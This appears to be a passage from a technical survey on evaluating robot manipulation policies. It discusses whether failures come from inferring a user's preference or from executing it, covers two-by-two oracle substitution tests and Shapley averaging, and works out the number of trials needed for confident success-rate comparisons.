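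The 96.4% measures how well the network recognises what a robot did in a recording, not how well it infers what a particular person wants. If a clip shows a mug with its handle outward, the network can describe the placement correctly, but the demonstrator may have placed it that way for convenience. In these experiments, both options are equally good until the user names one. The recognition part doesn't run when the finished robot is in use.

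Self-labelled training also worked on a real arm. In one test, the robot had to transfer a choice between passing near an obstacle and passing far from it, moving from pick-and-place to pushing a bowl. In the other, it had to transfer a choice between direct and bank shots from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the command in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 after plain fine-tuning. It completed the task in 38 trials, compared with 36, so measuring success alone would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

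### High following with low success

Hong and colleagues also tested the policy on new tasks before training it on any demonstrations of them. It followed the placement command in 80% of rollouts but completed only 67% of the tasks. It followed the grasp-height command in 88% of rollouts and completed 85% of the tasks.

The pattern was much clearer when each command combined a release height with a placement. The table covers 160 rollouts per policy. A policy that ignored the commands would follow both preferences about a quarter of the time.

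| Policy | Followed both preferences | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the new task | 62.5% | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.5% | 90.6% | 40.0% |
| Self-labelled training | 93.8% | 90.6% | 88.8% |

The untrained policy followed both preferences in 100 rollouts and completed the task in 54, with 47 rollouts doing both. So 53 of its 106 failed rollouts still met both preferences, and a score that counts preferences only when the task succeeds would ignore them. With labels of 0 and 1, SA would equal the last column and would rank plain fine-tuning above the untrained policy, even though the untrained policy followed the preferences more often.

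High command-following with low task success is the pattern expected from a skill deficit. The commands changed the robot's behaviour in the right direction, but the robot often couldn't complete the task with unfamiliar objects. Success rose to 90.6% after it trained on demonstrations of the new task. Plain fine-tuning on the same demonstrations reached the same success rate, but the policy no longer responded well to the commands. The demonstrations covered all four combinations of height and placement, so this second failure was in eliciting behaviours the policy had been trained on.

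"Skill" is meant broadly here, because the policy may have had trouble locating the new objects as well as moving them, and Hong and colleagues don't sort the failures by cause. Plain fine-tuning isn't always enough either. In the placement test, it raised success only from 67% to 69%, while self-labelled training from the same starting policy raised it to 86%. One possible reason is that this policy outputs a single action instead of sampling, so unlabelled demonstrations of both placements gave it conflicting targets. In the grasp-height test, both methods raised success from 85% to 95%.

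Recording choices in failed rollouts also helps when the question is which object the robot should handle. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested twelve policies in simulation on scenes where the instruction determined the right object. In 84.6% of the failures on eleven such scenes, the robot had moved a wrong object. The team then replayed 1,000 identical starting scenes, changing only which object the instruction named. Ten of the policies followed every version of the instruction in 3.9% of the scenes, compared with 16% for a chooser that ignores instructions. A GPT-6 agent managed 88%, so the requests were clear enough to follow. Li, Li and colleagues also checked the underlying manipulation skills and found that missing skill did not explain the result.

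### Preferences from past behaviour

LIBERO-PeRM and the experiments by Hong and colleagues both put the preference, or a hint about it, in the prompt. A robot in a home would often have to infer the preference from the person's past behavior. Among 2026 benchmarks, the closest tests of this inference use software agents.

*iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents 130 tasks with missing details and a simulated user with a history of 3,051 events. The agent can infer some of the details from the history and has to ask about the others. The best scores were 91.6% for completing the actions but only 47.7% for full success, because the agents often got the personal details wrong. This resembles how π0.5 finishes the task while ignoring the preference, though phone tasks don't involve physical manipulation.

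*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) spreads a user's feedback over 99 sessions and tests whether an agent learns when to ask, confirm or act alone. Even when agents had the correct preference available, they had difficulty overriding their default behavior, which better memory wouldn't fix.

Robot research covers parts of the same question. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) tests whether a model can use a questionnaire about a particular user's traits to predict which actions that user would prefer. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) deals with where a person wants objects to go, not how the arm should move them. *CarryOn* (2026) connects a lasting memory of the user's preferences to a VLA, but it is a robot system, not a benchmark. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) benchmarks memory in VLAs with 90 manipulation tasks. In most of them, the robot sees a cue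 that disappears before the robot has to act, so the memory only has to last for one rollout and doesn't concern a person's habits.

### Varying the tolerance

The other missing test would keep the preference fixed and change only how precisely the robot has to carry it out. Several 2026 benchmarks vary or measure precision without involving preferences. *ManipulationNet* (2026), the source of the peg tests for PACE and InsertAnything, has clearances as small as 0.02 mm. *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026) tests simulated peg insertion at tolerances of 3, 9 and 15 mm, with 300 new environments for each. *Labimus* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory, scores the same rollouts for completion and for accuracy. Of eight completed placements, only five were within 15 mm of the centre of the pan.

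*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing both language and precision. When the instruction changed from grasping a bottle's cap to grasping its body, all five VLAs tested scored 0% on the new request. In a separate peg task, scored by stage, π0.5 grasped the peg in 39% of trials but never aligned it with the hole. The results don't show how the change of instruction and the demand for precision affect each other, because they were in different tests.

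A benchmark could measure both preference following and precision in the mug task by asking for the handle to point outward to within 60, 20 or 5 degrees. Suppose a robot always follows the request, but its final angle has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. It would meet the three tolerances in about 100%, 82% and 26% of attempts. A second robot that was equally precise but turned the handle outward only half the time would score about 50%, 41% and 13%. The score at 60 degrees shows how often each robot turns the handle the right way, and the proportional drop between 60 and 5 degrees shows how precisely it does so.

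## Assigning a failure to inference or to control

An engineer whose robot keeps leaving the mug's handle against the wall has to decide whether to collect more preferences or more demonstrations. One way to decide is to watch the failed rollouts and label the first thing that went wrong in each. Another is oracle substitution, which means replacing one part of the system with a correct or much better version and measuring how many of the failures disappear.

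### Labelling the earliest fault

*In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels the failures of two policies that rely on the same perception tools. An object detector and a depth estimator locate the gripper and the objects named in the instruction. The first policy, VLA-Talker, receives these locations as text in its prompt and learns only to output actions. The second, Gen-CoT, has to generate the same information itself before it acts.

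The researchers assigned each failed rollout by hand to the earliest stage responsible. In a perception error, the tools supply wrong or missing information. In a grounding error, the policy has the right information but doesn't connect it to the right object. In a control error, the plan is right, but the movement is too imprecise.

| Earliest fault | Share of VLA-Talker's failures | Share of Gen-CoT's failures |
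|---|---|---|
| Perception | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Grounding | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| Control | 69.4% | 23.6% |

One of VLA-Talker's control errors occurred while the robot was putting a small object into a narrow compartment. The positions in the text were accurate to within 3 pixels and the gripper reached the right starting pose, but the object was slightly rotated and caught on the compartment's lip. In one of Gen-CoT's grounding errors, the policy's text described a cabinet door as opening to the right when it opened to the left, and the arm approached the wrong side.

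Yang and colleagues conclude that VLA-Talker would benefit most from a better low-level controller. The insertion case supports this, but the percentages are less certain than they look because the paper doesn't give the number of failures, the number of labellers or how often they agreed. If the 69.4% came from 50 failures, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 80%.

We also can't tell from the shares which policy makes more control errors. VLA-Talker succeeded in 97.4% of LIBERO rollouts, so if the labelled failures are typical of that benchmark, control errors ended about 1.8% of its rollouts. Gen-CoT's average success on LIBERO is 96.2%, 87.6% or 81.5%, depending on the table, so on the same assumption control errors would have ended 0.9%, 2.9% or 4.4% of its rollouts. VLA-Talker would make twice as many control errors as Gen-CoT by the first of these estimates, and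 fewer than half as many by the last.

Counting only the first fault also hides faults in later stages. Suppose a robot picks up the wrong mug in 50 of 100 rollouts and fails half of all placements, whichever mug it is holding. Of the 50 rollouts with the right mug, 25 fail at the placement and 25 succeed. First-fault labels assign 67% of the failures to grounding and 33% to control, although each stage goes wrong half the time. Fixing grounding completely would raise control's share to 100%, even though the robot would still fail the same half of its placements. VLA-Talker's high share of control errors may partly reflect its better grounding.

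*DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, avoids this problem by reporting how often each stage succeeds among the rollouts that reached it. In the mug example, that gives 50% for both stages. These rates can still mislead if the rollouts that reach a late stage are the easier ones. For example, if the robot finds the right mug only on uncluttered tables, the success rate for placing it covers only those tables.

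The first visible fault may not have caused the failure. A robot might reach for the wrong mug, correct itself, and then drop the right one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which studies navigation agents, uses automatic checks to find errors in perception, memory, planning and decisions. It then keeps only those that caused the failure and assigns the failure to the earliest one.

A correct statement of intent doesn't prove that the fault lies in the movement. *VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark, records whether a model names an obstacle correctly and whether its actions succeed. In 23.3% of one model's trajectories, it named the obstacle correctly but still failed. The paper cautions that these failures can't be attributed to action generation alone, because the model may have misjudged where the obstacle was.

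Studies that label failures disagree about which cause is more common:

- In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), a robot has to pick out one person's own object from similar ones. In simulation with a single camera, most failures were control failures that followed correct grounding.
- In *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 trials of a chained task, and every failure was a language error, such as carrying out the wrong subtask. The new policy in that paper had 13 successes, 6 language failures and 1 physical failure.
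- *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found nearly the opposite for π0.5, which had the lowest rate of semantic failures among the models tested but a relatively high rate of execution failures.

The studies differ in their tasks and in how they label failures. All of π0.5's failures in *APT* were language errors, so they give almost no evidence of how well it would have carried out the right subtask. The SO-101 study left misaligned placements out of both groups, though many engineers would count them as execution failures. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) sorted 180 failures and put 10% under "instruction adherence" and 6% under "language grounding", which are in different parts of its scheme, so a reader interested in language errors has to add the two.

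None of these schemes has a category for a wrongly inferred preference. To identify one, a labeller would need a record of what the system had inferred, as well as watching the robot.

### A two-by-two test

In oracle substitution, experimenters run the task with either the inferred or the true preference, and with either the robot's policy or a skilled teleoperator moving the same arm. This method doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a video. "Control" here covers everything after inference, so it includes elicitation as well as low-level skill. The numbers below are made up. Each is the share of rollouts that reach the goal and satisfy the person's true preference.

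| | Inferred preference | True preference |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 40% | 50% |
| Skilled teleoperator | 80% | 98% |

Together, the two repairs raise success by 58 points, but the share that each contributes depends on which comes first. Correcting the preference first adds 10 points, and the teleoperator then adds 48. Bringing in the teleoperator first adds 40 points, and the true preference then adds 18. Averaging the two orders gives

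inference: (10 + 18)/2 = 14 points

control: (48 + 40)/2 = 44 points

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats both orders equally, and the two shares always add up to the whole gain.

The order in which we substitute the true preference and the teleoperator affects how many percentage points each adds, because the success rates of inference and control multiply. The example is close to a system that infers the right preference 80% of the time and carries it out half the time, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Supplying the true preference adds more percentage points when the arm is better able to act on it. The order hardly affects the ratios, since the true preference multiplies success by 1.25 with the policy and by about 1.23 with the teleoperator.

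For an engineer who can make only one repair, the relevant comparison is between the results of each repair on its own, 50% and 80%, not between the averages. But the gain from the teleoperator shows only how much a better policy could improve the result, not how much of that improvement another 100 demonstrations would provide.

Giving the policy the true preference removes inference errors and leaves all other errors. The 50% of rollouts that still fail may include some in which the policy ignored the preference and others in which it tried to follow the preference but fumbled the manipulation. A person can separate these cases by choosing the policy's commands, as in the tests of the steerable VLA.

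The true preference also has to stay correct during the rollout. *From Grasps to Dexterity* (2026) replaced a learned high-level policy with correct subgoals taken from demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations per task, the low-level policy averaged 57.8% success with these subgoals, so better subgoals of this kind would not have removed the remaining failures. But the learned high-level policy sometimes did better than these subgoals, because a fixed sequence can't adapt when the object gets knocked aside. Similarly, "turn the wrist 180 degrees" stops being the right instruction if the mug has already rotated in the gripper, so the instruction should specify where the handle must end up.

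When a teleoperator carries out the inferred preference, most of the remaining failures come from inference, provided the operator follows that preference even when it looks wrong. An operator who assumes that people like handles within reach may turn a handle outward even when the system inferred a different preference, which hides the system's mistake. One precaution is to show the operator the placement that the reward model scores highest without mentioning what the person asked for.

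**The teleoperator with the true preference.** When this operator fails, the cause is something that neither repair removes. If this score were 60% instead of 98%, the wrist might be hitting its stop, the shelf might be too crowded for the requested placement, or the remote-control equipment might be at fault. Chen and colleagues measured this condition for ordinary tasks in RoboDojo, where the operators knew the goal. The operators' perfect score with the real arms ruled out a hardware limit. In simulation, they averaged 76.0%, compared with 8.8% for the best policy. Each had over 1,000 hours of practice in simulation and had helped build the dataset, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the 24-point shortfall. Before blaming the arm for a low score, experimenters should try another interface or a longer time limit.

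A teleoperator also replaces the policy's vision and its judgement about what to do next. Showing the operator only the robot's camera images makes the comparison fairer, though a person will still interpret those images better than most policies do.

### A published relative of the test

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) made similar substitutions at Google DeepMind. In their system, a vision-language model plans the steps and a VLA carries them out. They changed one component at a time and ran 200 simulated trials per task.

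With the VLA unchanged, a better planning setup raised success from 40.6% to 67.1% on long tasks, but only from 69.6% to 78.2% on short ones. This setup used contact information from the simulator that a real robot would not have. When a scripted controller replaced the VLA, the full system reached about 95% success. The controller knew the exact state of the simulation and almost always completed a command it could interpret. The experiment covers control and planning but not preference inference, because the planner had to work out which steps a task needs, not what a particular person prefers.

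Hu and colleagues' results also show how a replacement controller can make the test misleading. One VLA had extra training on demonstrations from the same simulator, yet it did worst of the three they compared, especially on long tasks. They think the extra training made it less responsive to changes in wording. In a separate test, they fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, and the success rate of the whole system fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. If engineers swap in a policy that moves better but follows commands less well, the two effects can cancel out, and control will look less important than it is.

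### When poor execution corrupts the preference

The two-by-two test treats the inferred preference as given. But when that preference is wrong, the policy's poor manipulation may be the cause, because people often judge the robot by watching its own rollouts.

Suppose a person likes a robot to set a mug down with its handle facing outward, but cares more about a clean placement. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an outward handle is worth 1 point and a clean placement 2 points. The policy places the mug cleanly in 30% of rollouts where it turns the wrist and in 90% of those where it doesn't. The person compares one rollout with the wrist turn and one without.

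If both placements are clean, or both are clumsy, the person picks the outward handle 73% of the time. But in 63% of pairs, only the outward placement is clumsy, and the person then picks it just 27% of the time. Over all pairs, the person picks the outward handle about 45% of the time. A reward model whose only input is the handle's direction would learn that this person slightly prefers the handle against the wall, and more comparisons would make that wrong estimate more precise.

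*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) reported an early version of this effect. The researchers tested an existing method called DemPref, which scores a trajectory as a weighted sum of features that an engineer lists in advance. The features were the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each of 500 simulated users gave one demonstration and then 10 preferences. After each preference, the researchers measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the one the robot chose.

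When it had all three features, DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's method, which learns the score from scratch with a neural network. When one feature was missing, DemPref got worse as it received more preferences. A user might have chosen a trajectory because it stayed away from the ball, but DemPref could fit that choice only by changing the weights for the bowl and the table. By the end, the neural network had lower regret.

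In the mug example, clean placement corresponds to the missing feature. The analogy is limited because Mehta and Losey removed a feature on purpose and their simulated users never had to judge clumsy motion. The 2026 toast experiment by Torne and colleagues is closer to the problem. People compared real rollouts that differed in both style and competence, and the policy trained on one overall preference did much worse than the one trained on separate criteria. This fits the explanation, but the experiment measured the final policy's success, not whether the reward model had learned the wrong preference.

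A fifth condition in the two-by-two test would measure the effect directly. The same people compare rollouts by the teleoperator, who performs every style equally cleanly. The system infers a second preference from their answers, and the teleoperator carries it out. If success rises from 80% to 94%, then 14 of the 18 points that the table assigns to inference were due to the clumsy rollouts, and more comparisons of the policy's own rollouts would not have recovered them.

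Inference errors can also affect how well the policy performs. If the system wrongly infers that the mug must be held by its handle, the policy has to attempt a harder grasp and drops the mug more often. Correcting the inferred preference then makes the arm look more skilful, even though the policy hasn't changed. If the true preference is harder to satisfy than the inferred one, correcting the inference can lower task success.

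### A practical protocol

A team without the time for a full study can still separate the main causes in four steps.

1. Confirm the inferred preference with the user. The team can state it in words ("You want the handle facing outward") or show two equally clean placements and ask which is better. If the user disagrees with the system, the team should fix inference first.
2. Test the required motion without any preference. The motion becomes the whole task, for example turning a mug until its handle lines up with a strip of tape. If the policy does this well but leaves the handle against the wall when the user's preference is in the prompt, the problem is elicitation.
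3. Vary the tolerance, as in the proposed handle test with limits of 60, 20 and 5 degrees. If the team records the final angle of each placement, one set of rollouts gives the success rate at every tolerance.
4. Ask a teleoperator to perform the motions that the policy fails. One clean success shows that the hardware can do it.

The starting positions and the scoring should be the same in every condition. RoboDojo overlays a saved image of the layout on the live camera view so that staff can put each object back where it was. Three evaluators then score the recording independently in a double-blind procedure. Blind scoring matters even more for preferences, because an evaluator who knows that the robot had the true preference may score a handle at 40 degrees more generously.

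### How many trials the test needs

Many robot experiments use ten trials per condition, which is rarely enough for this purpose. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate. For an observed rate p in n independent trials, its ends are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for every possible result out of ten. The table applies the formula to the two-by-two example, with the most likely result in each condition.

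| Condition | Successes in 10 | 95% interval | Successes in 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 4 | 17–69% | 40 | 31–50% |
| True preference | 5 | 24–76% | 50 | 40–60% |
| Teleoperator | 8 | 49–94% | 80 | 71–87% |
| Both | 10 | 72–100% | 98 | 93–99% |

With ten trials per condition, the policy would do no better with the true preference than with the inferred one in about 41% of experiments, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that inference was fine. The averaged shares are 14 and 44 points, each plus or minus about 25 points. With 100 trials per condition, that margin shrinks to about 8 points.

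Ten trials per repair can't even show which cause is larger. The difference between the two shares (44 − 14 = 30 points) always equals the difference between the results of the two single repairs (80 − 50). With ten trials of each repair, the margin of error on that difference is about 40 points.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that a team needs about 356 trials per policy for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one at the usual 5% significance level. The same calculation gives about 390 trials per condition for 40% against 50%, but only about 40 for 50% against 80%. A team can therefore find out which repair helps more with a manageable number of trials, even if it can't measure the smaller effect. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for detecting differences of less than 10 percentage points. That is a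 bare minimum, since 100 trials per condition would detect the gap between 40% and 50% only about 30% of the time.

Perfect and zero scores need intervals too. According to *Physical AI*, 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, so a teleoperator's perfect score doesn't quite rule out a hardware problem. *DuoBench* reports several real tests with no successes in 15 rollouts. The interval for that result reaches 20%, so a policy that never turned the wrist in 15 rollouts could still turn it in as many as one in five.

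Graded scores can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring and 18 with a continuous score. For the mug, the handle's final angle could serve as that score. Sequential tests save more trials by letting experimenters stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison* (2026) presents a procedure that combines sequential tests with graded scores. Without such a procedure, checking after every trial and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) supplements a few real trials with many simulated ones while aiming to keep the confidence interval valid for the real robot.

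All these calculations assume independent trials, but repeated rollouts for one user are not independent tests of inference. If the system has inferred that person's preferences incorrectly, it will be wrong every time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about unfamiliar objects, saying that the number of objects matters rather than the number of rollouts. With 100 rollouts per condition, a team learns much more about inference from 50 people with two rollouts each than from five people with 20 each.
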